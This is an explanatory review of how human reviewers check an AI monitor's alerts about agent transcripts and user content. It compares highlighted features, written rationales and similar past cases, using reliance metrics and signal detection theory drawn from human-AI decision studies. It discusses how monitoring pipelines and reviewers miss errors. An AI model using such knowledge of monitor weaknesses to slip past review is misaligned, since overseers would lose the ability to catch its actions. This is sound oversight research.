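# Showing human reviewers similar past cases when they check an AI monitor's alerts

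## Monitor alerts, human reviewers and three kinds of explanation

Companies that run AI systems at scale use other automated systems to check on them. A monitor, often a language model itself, reads a piece of user content or the record of an AI agent's work and either flags or clears it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands or using websites.) Monitors make mistakes, so people check some of the verdicts. Beside a verdict, these reviewers may see the item with the suspicious words highlighted, a written paragraph of reasons, or similar past items and what they turned out to be. Researchers in human-computer interaction have compared such displays for years, mostly in tasks far from AI monitoring. They don't yet know which display helps reviewers catch more of a monitor's mistakes.

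### From item to decision

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes how monitoring works for agents that AI companies use in their own work. The company keeps a transcript of the agent's actions, and a monitor later reads it and flags anything suspicious. Further filters may remove some of the flags. The rest become alerts, and a human reviewer judges whether each one is a real concern and what to do about it. This monitoring is called "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

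Content moderation works in much the same way. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe a detection stage that passes cases to human review and appeals, where language models summarise long evidence for the reviewer and draft explanations that refer to the platform's policy. Anthropic has described a monitor for agents that operate a computer. It summarises the activity and assigns it a class of harm, which determines what people review.

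Both the monitor and the reviewer can make errors. The monitor can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or clear a harmful one (a false negative). The reviewer can then uphold a false alert or dismiss a true one. Accepting an automated verdict that is wrong is called over-reliance, and rejecting one that is right is called under-reliance. A well-known cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of doing one's own checking.

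A reviewer who sees only alerts doesn't see the monitor's false negatives, so explanations can help with those only if the company also sends reviewers a sample of cleared items. The filters also drop some cases before they reach a reviewer. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that testers write to contain harmful actions) but not how many of these reach a human. GovAI also asks companies to publish the share of such attacks that reviewers escalate once they see them, which would measure the reviewer's error separately from the monitor's.

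### One alert, three explanations

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. During a 200-step session, the agent permanently deletes a directory called "customer_exports", and the monitor flags the session. The agent had created that directory itself at step 12 as scratch space for the test. Nobody has lost anything, so the alert is false, but the reviewer does not know this yet.

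A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how far it moved the verdict, and the display highlights the parts with high scores. Some methods compute the scores from the model's internals. Others, such as LIME, fit a simpler model to the original's inputs and outputs and take the scores from that. On this alert, the display would highlight the delete command and the word "customer". Similar displays already exist for AI safety. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label. The highlighting may describe the monitor accurately and still not lead the reviewer to step 12. Chen, Liao and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work to explain why in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Attributions show how the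 model decides, and reviewers have to notice for themselves where that differs from how the decision should be made. Agent records add another difficulty. *From Features to Actions* (2026) lists reasoning about time and awareness of tools and system state among the things that standard attribution methods lack, and judging whether this deletion was harmless requires them.

A rationale is a free-text explanation. Here it might read: "The agent permanently deleted customer data without asking. The task was to repair a test, and nothing in the request allowed the removal of files." This rationale is fluent but wrong about the customer data. In the fake-review task of *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants strongly preferred written explanations to highlighted words and found them clearer and more persuasive. That persuasiveness is useful when the verdict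 is right, but it can mislead reviewers when the verdict is wrong. A rationale also may not describe what produced the verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) points out that developers of safety classifiers often present a model's reasoning as its explanation, generally without analyzing whether the two match.

A precedent is a similar past item, shown with the monitor's verdict on it and its confirmed outcome (what later investigation found). The reviewer of the deletion might see two. In the first, an agent that was fixing a build deleted a backup directory; the monitor flagged it, and investigators found that the agent had destroyed the only copy. In the second, an agent deleted a folder of test files; the monitor cleared it, and a later check found that the agent had generated the files an hour before. Neither precedent settles the present case, but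 comparing them could prompt the reviewer to check who made the directory and so find step 12. A reviewer in a hurry may instead notice that "customer_exports" sounds more like a backup than like test files, and uphold the alert.

### How a system finds similar cases

The stored set of past items, the case file, may hold many thousands of records, so software has to pick the precedents. The usual way is to run every item through a model that turns it into a long list of numbers, an embedding. Training arranges these numbers so that items with similar content get similar lists. The software then compares the new item's list with each stored one. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows:

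cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If each item has only two numbers, a new alert at (3, 4) and a stored case at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The same alert and a stored case at (4, −3) score 0. The stored item with the highest score is the nearest neighbour. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, picked their examples this way for a bird identification task. They compared photographs by the activity in a late layer of the image classifier and showed the two closest matches from its training data. To show one flagged and one cleared precedent, a system can search each group separately, but the best match in one of the groups may then be rather distant. A larger set of stored cases makes close matches more likely.

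A high similarity score means that two items are close under the measure in use, but that measure may not capture what decides the case. For example, two sessions with almost identical delete commands can differ in the one fact that matters.

Researchers also use "example-based explanation" for class prototypes and counterfactual examples, neither of which is a precedent. A class prototype is a typical member of a category, such as a textbook harmful deletion, and it doesn't change with the alert under review. A counterfactual example is an invented variant of the present item that would get the opposite verdict, such as the same session with the developer's permission written in. Because it never happened, no investigation could have confirmed its outcome. A confirmed outcome is a large part of what makes a precedent useful. Chen and colleagues note that similar instances with both the model's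 prediction and the true answer can show people how the model goes wrong. Casolin and colleagues left both labels off their bird photographs, which makes their examples less informative.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch the mistakes

To see how an explanation affects people's decisions, experimenters often have them decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice. In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 items alone and gets 75 right, while the monitor gets 80 right. The reviewer is wrong on 20 of the 80 items the monitor gets right, and right on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. The reviewer then sees the monitor's verdicts with an explanation, in display A or display B, and decides again, keeping every answer that matches the monitor's.

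| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the monitor is right | 68 of 80 (85%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Accuracy when the monitor is wrong | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 14 of 15 (93%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Final decisions that agree with the monitor | 74 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

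Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial decisions that reviewers correct when the AI's advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right initial decisions that they keep when the AI's advice is wrong. Calculating either measure requires a record of what the reviewer decided before seeing the advice. With only final decisions, researchers can still compare accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but they can't tell whether wrong advice misled a reviewer or the reviewer would have been wrong anyway.

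Overall accuracy is the same for displays A and B. Both reach complementary performance, meaning that the person and monitor together beat the person alone (75) and the monitor alone (80). But reviewers leave ten of the monitor's twenty mistakes uncorrected with display B, compared with six with display A. Display B offsets these four extra errors with four more correct decisions in cases where the monitor was right.

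Something similar happened in Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment. People who saw the AI's answer with no explanation improved by 7.2 percentage points between their first and final decisions, and people who also saw similar photographs improved by 7.3. Judging by accuracy alone, the photographs would seem to have had no effect. But relative AI reliance was 41.1% without the photographs and 49.0% with them, while relative self-reliance was 88.8% without and 79.3% with. Individuals varied a great deal, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead in the same way. Written explanations raised one such score, appropriate reliance, by 2.1 points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could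 easily be due to chance.

These shares can differ depending on whether they are calculated over decisions or over people. Suppose one participant starts with one wrong answer and fails to correct it, while another starts with two and corrects both, and the AI's advice is right each time. Pooling the decisions gives a relative AI reliance of 2/3, because the second participant counts twice. Averaging the two participants' shares gives 1/2. Casolin and colleagues average over people to avoid giving more weight to participants who start with more wrong answers.

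Reviewers can also easily get a high catch rate by distrusting everything. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over some 40,000 plays, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players could therefore get a perfect catch rate either by telling threats from safe commands or by blocking many of both. The game is weak evidence of rates at work, because it had no monitor, about a third of its commands were threats, and players knew it was a test.

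Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, keeps them apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person wants before giving one of the two answers. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

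d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies d′ and c to advice-taking. We can do the same with the table by counting acceptance of a right verdict as a hit and acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm. Display A has H = 85% and F = 30%, which gives d′ = 1.56 and c = −0.26. Display B has H = 90% and F = 50%, which gives d′ = 1.28 and c = −0.64. With display B, the reviewer is somewhat worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones and more willing to accept either.

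*Beyond AI advice* finds that leaning towards accepting the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. If the acceptance rates in the table stay the same and the monitor is right on 95 items in 100, reviewers judge 88% of items correctly with display B and 84% with display A. If the monitor is right on only 20 in 100, as may happen when most alerts are false, they judge 58% correctly with display B and 73% with display A.

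Benk and Miller found a shift of this sort in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present among sixteen words. Some of them had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between designs. But in all three designs that included an AI recommendation, people required less evidence before declaring a theme present than people who worked without AI. Those who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation required about as much evidence as those working unaided. Task knowledge improved sensitivity but had no effect on how much evidence people required. Experienced reviewers may therefore be susceptible to the same shift, though word puzzles are very different from incident review.

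The criterion can also move towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Because the auditors were models, the study does not show whether long rationales make human reviewers suspicious in the same way.

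### The gap in the evidence

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared precedents, feature attributions and rationales on alerts about AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the wider problem of making human oversight of agents effective as underexplored. The nearest human experiments are three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), each of which had twelve people check the work of a web-browsing agent. The studies compared layouts for the agent's record, such as a flowchart, a set of citations and a list of the task's requirements. With the final design, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted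 a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's "reasonable" process, which is some reason to worry about well-written rationales.

Experiments on other tasks test explanations that are more like similar past cases, but in settings less like the review of monitor alerts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), for example, reanalyses a study of deceptive text in which people saw two nearest neighbours, highlighted words, or words highlighted at random. The participants in such experiments are rarely professionals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Seven studies reported that their intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it worsened it, and six found no explicit effect.

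## Income and occupation predictions: two similar cases against highlighted features

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in favour of precedents. They had the same people work with highlighted features on some items and with similar past cases on others. Each past case included the AI's prediction and the true answer, which made it a full precedent. Participants made better decisions with the precedents, and much of the gain seems to have come from knowing whether the AI had been right about the similar cases.

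### What the participants did

Twenty-six people took part, split evenly between two tasks. In the income task, they read nine facts about a person from US census data, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the occupation task, they read a short online biography and judged whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The AI in both tasks was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

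After five practice items with feedback, each participant judged 16 items without the AI's help. They then judged the same 16 in a new order, with the AI's prediction and an explanation, while speaking their thoughts aloud. Eight of the items came with feature attributions from LIME, shown as a bar chart for the income profiles and as coloured words for the biographies. The other eight each came with its two nearest neighbours from the AI's training data. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was wrong on 6 of each participant's 16, three with each type of explanation, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

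| Decisions that were right | Alone | With attributions | With precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all items | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Occupation, all items | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Occupation, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Occupation, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

The rows for all items are the averages Chen and colleagues report, and the other rows are calculated from their counts of individual decisions. With precedents, people achieved complementary performance on both tasks, meaning they did better than they had alone and better than the AI. With attributions, they did so only on occupation, by two points.

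The rows where the AI was wrong matter most for reviewing a monitor, and they support a narrower claim. With precedents, people caught about as many of the AI's mistakes as they had alone, while accepting much more of its good advice. With attributions, they caught roughly half as many mistakes as they had alone. On income, people with attributions accepted 86% of the AI's right predictions and 82% of its wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ = 0.17). People with precedents accepted 91% of the right predictions and 62% of the wrong ones (d′ = 1.03).

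### Why people overruled the AI

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to identify three ways participants came to reject a prediction. One was having a strong hunch about the answer. For example, a participant who knew a little about trucking ignored the AI's prediction for a truck driver because they thought private haulage pays well.

Other participants used what they knew about the features to find fault with the AI's reasoning. When shown attributions, they disagreed with a weight or noticed an omission, such as when the display highlighted "university" in a biography but not "adjunct". When shown precedents, they compared the people described. One participant, who saw the prediction "teacher", noticed that the biography and both precedents mentioned sophisticated art venues, and that both precedents were about professors. That participant learned from the precedents which detail to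 look at. This happened more often with biographies than with income profiles.

The remaining route was to notice a sign that the AI was unreliable on this kind of item. Similar past cases made this easy, because the display showed when the AI had got them wrong.

Highlighting features seems to have weakened people's trust in their own hunches. In eight income decisions, a participant had been right without the AI and then accepted its wrong prediction. In five of these, the participant said they had little idea and deferred to the AI. In the other three, the participant considered only some of the features and agreed with the explanation. The occupation task had ten such mistakes, and in four of them the participant found fault with the highlighting but still followed the AI. One person complained that the coloured words made them "think less". The similar cases appeared beside the item,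 so people could read the item first and ignore the cases when they felt sure.

### The AI's record on the neighbours

Chen and colleagues also counted decisions by whether the AI had been right about both neighbours, one or neither. They present these counts separately for participants who started with a right answer and those who started with a wrong one. The table below combines the two groups and shows the number of final decisions that were right.

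| AI's record on the two neighbours | Income, AI wrong | Income, AI right | Occupation, AI wrong | Occupation, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 11 of 13 | no cases | 9 of 10 | no cases |
| Right on one | 1 of 9 | 10 of 16 | 4 of 13 | 17 of 21 |
| Right on both | 3 of 17 | 49 of 49 | 6 of 16 | 38 of 44 |

When the AI was wrong and had also been wrong on both neighbours, people nearly always reached the right answer. When the AI was wrong but had been right on both neighbours, people were right in only 3 of 17 cases on income and 6 of 16 on occupation. Oversight with the same display was therefore very good or very poor, depending on which neighbours the search returned.

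Part of the reason is that a bad record was informative. In all 23 cases where the AI had got both neighbours wrong, it was wrong on the present item too. A mixed record was uninformative, because the AI was then wrong 36% of the time on income and 38% on occupation, close to its overall error rate of 37.5%. After a clean record it was still wrong 26% of the time on income and 27% on occupation. That justifies a little more confidence in the AI, but participants gave it much more. On income, they had been right on their own on 6 of the 17 errors that came with a clean record, and the precedents cut this to 3. On occupation, the number fell only from 7 to 6.

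Across the two tasks, a clean record also accompanied more of the AI's 78 errors than the double warning did (33 against 23).

How much reasoning did the precedents require? Chen and colleagues point out that simply copying the true answer of the nearest neighbour would have given 63% accuracy on income and 60% on occupation, and infer that participants had to do more than copy. They did, but perhaps not much more. Someone who followed the AI except when it had been wrong on both neighbours would have been right on 78 of the 104 income decisions, or 75%, which is better than the participants managed. This rule comes from the same small set of decisions that it is scored on, so the exact figure means little. It does suggest that a reader of the display could have done well without comparing the people in it at all. (On occupation, the rule is less use, because rejecting one profession leaves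 four others.)

The attributions also contained a warning. When the weights for and against a prediction nearly balance, the model is close to changing its answer. By Chen and colleagues' measure of balance, the AI was wrong on 20 of the 33 balanced income items and 19 of the other 71. On occupation, it was wrong on 21 of the 31 balanced items and 18 of the other 73. This warning covered more of the AI's errors than the AI being wrong on both neighbours did, though it also produced false alarms. But participants rarely noticed it, and they were right on only 9 of the 41 items where it accompanied an AI error. The precedents may have done better partly because "the AI got both of these wrong" is much easier to read off a screen than the balance of a bar chart.

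If so, a company might get some of the benefit by showing a number. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, describe a score that a system computes from similar past cases. In its simplest version, the system finds the k nearest cases and counts those whose true answer matches the present advice (n₊) and those whose true answer differs (n₋):

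C = (n₊ − n₋) / k

If seven of ten neighbours match, the score is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the system can explain it in a sentence that gives the two counts. More complex versions give closer cases more weight. This score differs from the AI's record, which is how often the AI was right about those neighbours, and one can support the AI's prediction when the other counts against it. Suppose the AI predicts a high income now, but earlier predicted low incomes for two neighbours who earned a lot. Its record on them is bad, but their true incomes support its current prediction. A display for reviewers should therefore keep the two measures separate. Chen and colleagues did not test either one as a number on its own.

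### How much weight the result can bear

The largest problem with the comparison is that the precedents came with true answers and the attributions did not, so people with precedents had more information as well as a different kind of explanation. A fairer test would have told the attribution group how the AI had done on the same two neighbours. The study also had no condition in which people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. A wrong prediction might have misled people just as badly without the attributions.

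Thirteen people per task is also very few. The improvement from precedents over working alone was significant at the 5% level for occupation (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends. The cells in the table of neighbours are even smaller, and each participant contributed several decisions to them.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company, and 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. Such people know that a model's errors tend to cluster, and several said so. Talking aloud also keeps attention on the explanation, which probably favours precedents, since they take more effort to read than highlights. The five people who had done worst alone went from 43.8% to 52.5% with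 precedents, which hints that knowledge of the task itself matters less and fits the idea that anyone can use the AI's record. But people chosen for a low first score usually improve on the second attempt anyway.

Participants also saw more AI errors than usual. The AI was right on 62.5% of the items they saw, but on a normal sample it was right 80.8% of the time on income and 75.4% on occupation. If people kept making right decisions at the rates in the first table, their accuracy on a normal sample with precedents would be about 81% on income and 76% on occupation. The complementary performance would almost disappear, because these figures are barely higher than the AI's own. Attributions would still do worse than precedents, at 73% on both tasks. In practice, people who saw fewer errors would probably also trust the AI more.

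Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) partially replicated the study in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, using language models in place of people. They rebuilt both tasks and gave them to 14 models, each of which answered 416 items per condition. On income, people had done best on average with precedents, second best with no AI and third best with attributions. Every model's ranking correlated positively with this order. Only four models matched it exactly, but an exact match matters less here because the human averages for no AI and attributions were half a percentage point apart. On biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. As in the original study, the unaided condition omitted the AI's prediction, so the replication can't separate the effect of advice from that of explanation.

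An experiment by Wang and Yin, however, found no advantage for examples over attributions. It showed participants only examples that the model had got right, always one from the predicted class and one from another. Chen and colleagues suspect that this removed the sign of unreliability that their own participants relied on, which is plausible given the counts above. Examples without outcomes, such as the bird photographs in Casolin and colleagues' experiment, also lack this sign.

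### The case against explaining by cases

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that designers should avoid explaining predictions with similar cases unless the model itself works by looking up similar cases. A random forest does not, so presenting two similar people as the reason for its prediction misdescribes how it works. Sometimes the cases also contradict the prediction. In an earlier study of predicted reoffending that Dodge co-wrote, participants saw how many past defendants with identical features had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those defendants had the outcome that the display was supposed to justify.

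Dodge also doubts that the distance between cases means much. In chess, the board contains everything relevant, so two similar boards probably call for similar moves. A car insurer's records leave out things like a driver's drinking or taste for risk, and adding one of these could change which past customers count as nearest. The past data must also still exist, and the company must be free to show it, which is difficult when even an anonymised case can identify someone. People seem to dislike these explanations too. In two studies that compared four styles of explanation, cases scored lowest on perceived fairness. Dodge cites another experiment in which examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong.

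The charge of misdescription is serious for somebody who wants to know how a model works, but a reviewer needs to find out whether a particular verdict is wrong. A display whose past cases contradict the verdict is useful for that, because it gives the reviewer a reason to look again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the answer, and that whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning is "largely irrelevant". The paper gives the example of a maze. If an AI claims that there is a way through and marks the path, anyone can trace it to check.

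This supports precedents less than it might appear to, because a reviewer can't trace a past case the way they can trace a path. Fok lists nearest neighbours among the explanations that don't allow verification. But a precedent can change the reviewer's estimate of how likely the verdict is to be wrong, or suggest a fact to verify elsewhere, such as who created the "customer_exports" directory.

People's dislike of precedents is a weak objection to using them when the aim is to catch errors. The fairness studies asked people whether a decision about somebody was just. In Chen and colleagues' study, 11 participants preferred attributions, 10 preferred precedents and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred attributions had done better with precedents.

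The objection about distance is much harder to answer. In 33 cases the AI was wrong but had predicted both neighbours correctly, as one would expect when the recorded features miss something that decides the case. Labelling such neighbours "similar" falsely reassures the reviewer. Privacy also remains a problem if the case file holds users' own content.

### Convincing is not the same as correct

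Several studies have asked people to rate explanations that use similar cases, and the results are easy to misread as evidence about whether people catch errors. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson showed 89 people predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with the most similar past case, shown in one of four ways: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in prose, or beside the most similar case with the opposite outcome. About half of the predictions were wrong, and participants were not told which. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it gave good information, whether it was convincing and whether it led them to trust the system's future decisions.

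Participants rated the nearest case plus the opposite case about 0.3 points less convincing than the nearest case alone, and about 0.4 points less informative than the nearest case with a table. Neither the table nor the prose made a significant difference compared with the nearest case alone. How close the past case was to the present one affected the ratings for conviction and trust, and whether the prediction was wrong affected all three ratings. Gates and colleagues think that distant cases and wrong predictions lowered the ratings, but say that their analysis can't establish the direction of these effects.

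A designer who wanted satisfied users would leave out the opposite case, but a reviewer may be better off seeing it. Half of the predictions were wrong, so people had good reason to be less convinced, and the opposite case may have reminded them of that. The study can't show whether the opposite case helps reviewers, because participants never had to say whether a prediction was right.

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested whether similar cases make errors more acceptable, and found that they can. In two experiments with a total of 349 people, participants rated the correctness of a program's readings of handwritten digits on a five-point scale. Some saw the three nearest images from the training data, and others saw three unrelated digits. If the program had read a 6 as a 0, for example, the nearest images might be 0s that looked rather like 6s. People who saw the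 nearest images rated the program's mistakes as more correct than the others did, at 1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in the second. The images did not change their ratings of its right answers. The effect is small, and on average people still recognised the mistakes as mistakes. But everyone in these experiments could read digits, while a reviewer checking a long agent transcript has much less basis for recognising a mistake.

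Choosing different cases can reduce the problem. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, repeated the exercise with numerals in Kannada, an Indian script that would be unfamiliar to most of their 98 English-speaking participants. One group saw the nearest neighbours. The other saw typical examples of the numeral the program had named, so that a misread numeral would look out of place among them. The group with typical examples rated the program's mistakes as less correct (2.49 against 2.83) and its right answers about the same (4.33 against 4.35). They were also faster, taking about 13 seconds per item against 16. But the groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they rated the examples or how much they trusted the system, so a company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the typical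 examples.

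## Image identification: examples without outcomes and examples from rival classes

Chen and colleagues' participants caught about as many of the AI's mistakes with precedents as they had alone. In a larger experiment, Casolin and colleagues found that similar photographs made people more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The photographs came without outcomes and usually showed the species the AI had named. Much of the other research on images has looked for examples that mislead people less, and the most promising idea is to include examples of the AI's runner-up answers.

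### Neighbours without labels

The 274 participants were psychology students, other people at the researchers' university and online workers. Each named the birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture of every species, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 7 of the 12. Casolin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw either the pixels that had contributed to it, the two nearest neighbours from the training data, or those neighbours with their influential pixels highlighted.

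| Display | Accuracy alone | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Attributions | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Neighbours | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Highlighted neighbours | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups ended more accurate than they began and more accurate than the AI, with similar final scores. They differed more in how they relied on the AI. Relative AI reliance (how often people correct a wrong answer when the AI is right) varied between the groups by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007), as did relative self-reliance (how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, p = 0.008).

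Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw neighbours to find out where the differences lay. The pooled group's relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 percentage points higher than that of the group shown attributions (99% confidence interval). Its relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower than that of the group shown only the AI's answer (95% confidence interval), but not significantly lower than that of the group shown attributions. These intervals are wide, and the pooled group includes the people who saw highlighted neighbours, who did worst on self-reliance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that neighbours make people readier to switch to the AI's answer, right or wrong, but weaker evidence about how much harm plain neighbours do on their own.

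The differences in reliance appeared only among people who were at least as accurate as the AI before seeing its advice. This is worrying because companies presumably want reviewers like these, though splitting the groups by ability makes the result less certain.

In a second part of the experiment, people used the explanations to guess what the AI had answered for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had chosen, people shown neighbours guessed its answer 33.6 points more often than people shown attributions. So the neighbours made the AI's answer easier to recognise, but that doesn't help anyone judge whether the answer is right. In the main part of the experiment, both neighbours belonged to the AI's chosen species in 10 of the 12 trials, including 4 of its 5 mistakes. Participants who checked the neighbours when the AI was wrong would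 therefore usually have seen two birds of the species it had wrongly chosen.

### Examples that agree with a wrong answer

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) varied whether the explanation agreed with the AI's answer. The researchers tested how well 136 people could identify birds, then had them name 12 more, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. Some participants got a sentence describing the bird, and others got the three most similar training photographs, again without labels. The AI was right on six of the 12 birds. The explanation matched the AI's answer for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

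Morrison and colleagues call an explanation correct if it matches the AI's answer. If the AI names the wrong species, three photographs of that species count as a correct explanation. The most useful displays can count as incorrect under this definition. For example, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but the three most similar photographs were all of Tennessee warblers. With the species names attached, those photographs would have shown people the right answer.

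*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises the main result: explanations that did not match the AI's answer lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. But according to Casolin and colleagues, photographs that matched a wrong answer misled experts more easily than non-experts. They suggest that people treated agreement between the photographs and the answer as a reason to trust the AI, and did not use the photographs to check it. Experts may be more prone to this because they can see that the photographs and the answer agree, but that is a guess. Many participants were also much less accurate than the AI, so following it was often sensible.

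The harm may also last. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations left people worse at the task after they stopped working with the AI. Someone who reviews alerts all day would see far more explanations than those participants did.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Like Casolin and colleagues, Wang and Yin (2021) found that examples can fail to help. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Each person made 32 predictions, before and after seeing the AI's, with one of five displays: no explanation, one of two kinds of feature attribution, nearest neighbours, or a counterfactual example. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, attributions helped people accept right predictions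 and reject wrong ones, but examples did not.

The best-supported explanation for the conflict is still Chen and colleagues' suggestion that their participants could see the AI's past mistakes and Wang and Yin's could not. Casolin and colleagues' participants couldn't either, because the researchers deliberately removed labels that would have given one group information the attribution group lacked. This made the comparison between two styles of explanation fair, but a company that already holds the outcomes of past alerts has no reason to hide them. The explanation remains an inference because none of these experiments gave people the same neighbours with and without outcomes.

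The results may also conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Casolin and colleagues' significant result on wrong advice came from comparing neighbours with the AI's answer alone, a condition that Chen and colleagues did not include. Both studies compared neighbours with attributions. Chen and colleagues found that neighbours had a large advantage in catching errors, while Casolin and colleagues found a small disadvantage that could be due to chance.

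Other explanations, such as the effect of thinking aloud on Chen and colleagues' participants, are more speculative. Prior knowledge could matter too. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests, and Wang and Yin concluded that the effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, likewise found that 96 people responded very differently to examples of familiar and unfamiliar numerals. But these studies don't agree on whether knowledge protects people, and in the bird experiments it seems to have made some people easier to mislead.

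The difference between pictures and text does not explain these results well. Examples did not help in Wang and Yin's tasks, even though those tasks used tables of facts, as Chen and colleagues' income task did. Casolin and colleagues also cite an image experiment by Humer in which examples helped people identify wrong advice but attributions had no significant effect.

### Why one-sided examples persuade

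A classifier often mistakes one bird for another because the two look alike. If it wrongly labels a bird a Caspian tern and the display shows the most similar photographs of Caspian terns, the person checking the label sees a close resemblance and agrees. They don't see the other kinds of tern that the bird resembles just as well.

The problem is easier to see as a ratio. How strongly a photograph favours species A over species B depends on

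P(photo | A) / P(photo | B)

where P(photo | A) is the chance that a bird of species A would look like this. Examples of A help people to judge the top of the ratio but give them no information about the bottom. Suppose that 30% of Caspian terns would look like this, and so would 30% of elegant terns. The ratio is then 1, and the photograph favours neither species, however well it matches the Caspian terns. Alerts have the same problem. Five past deletions that destroyed data may all look like the deletion of "customer_exports", and so may hundreds of harmless ones.

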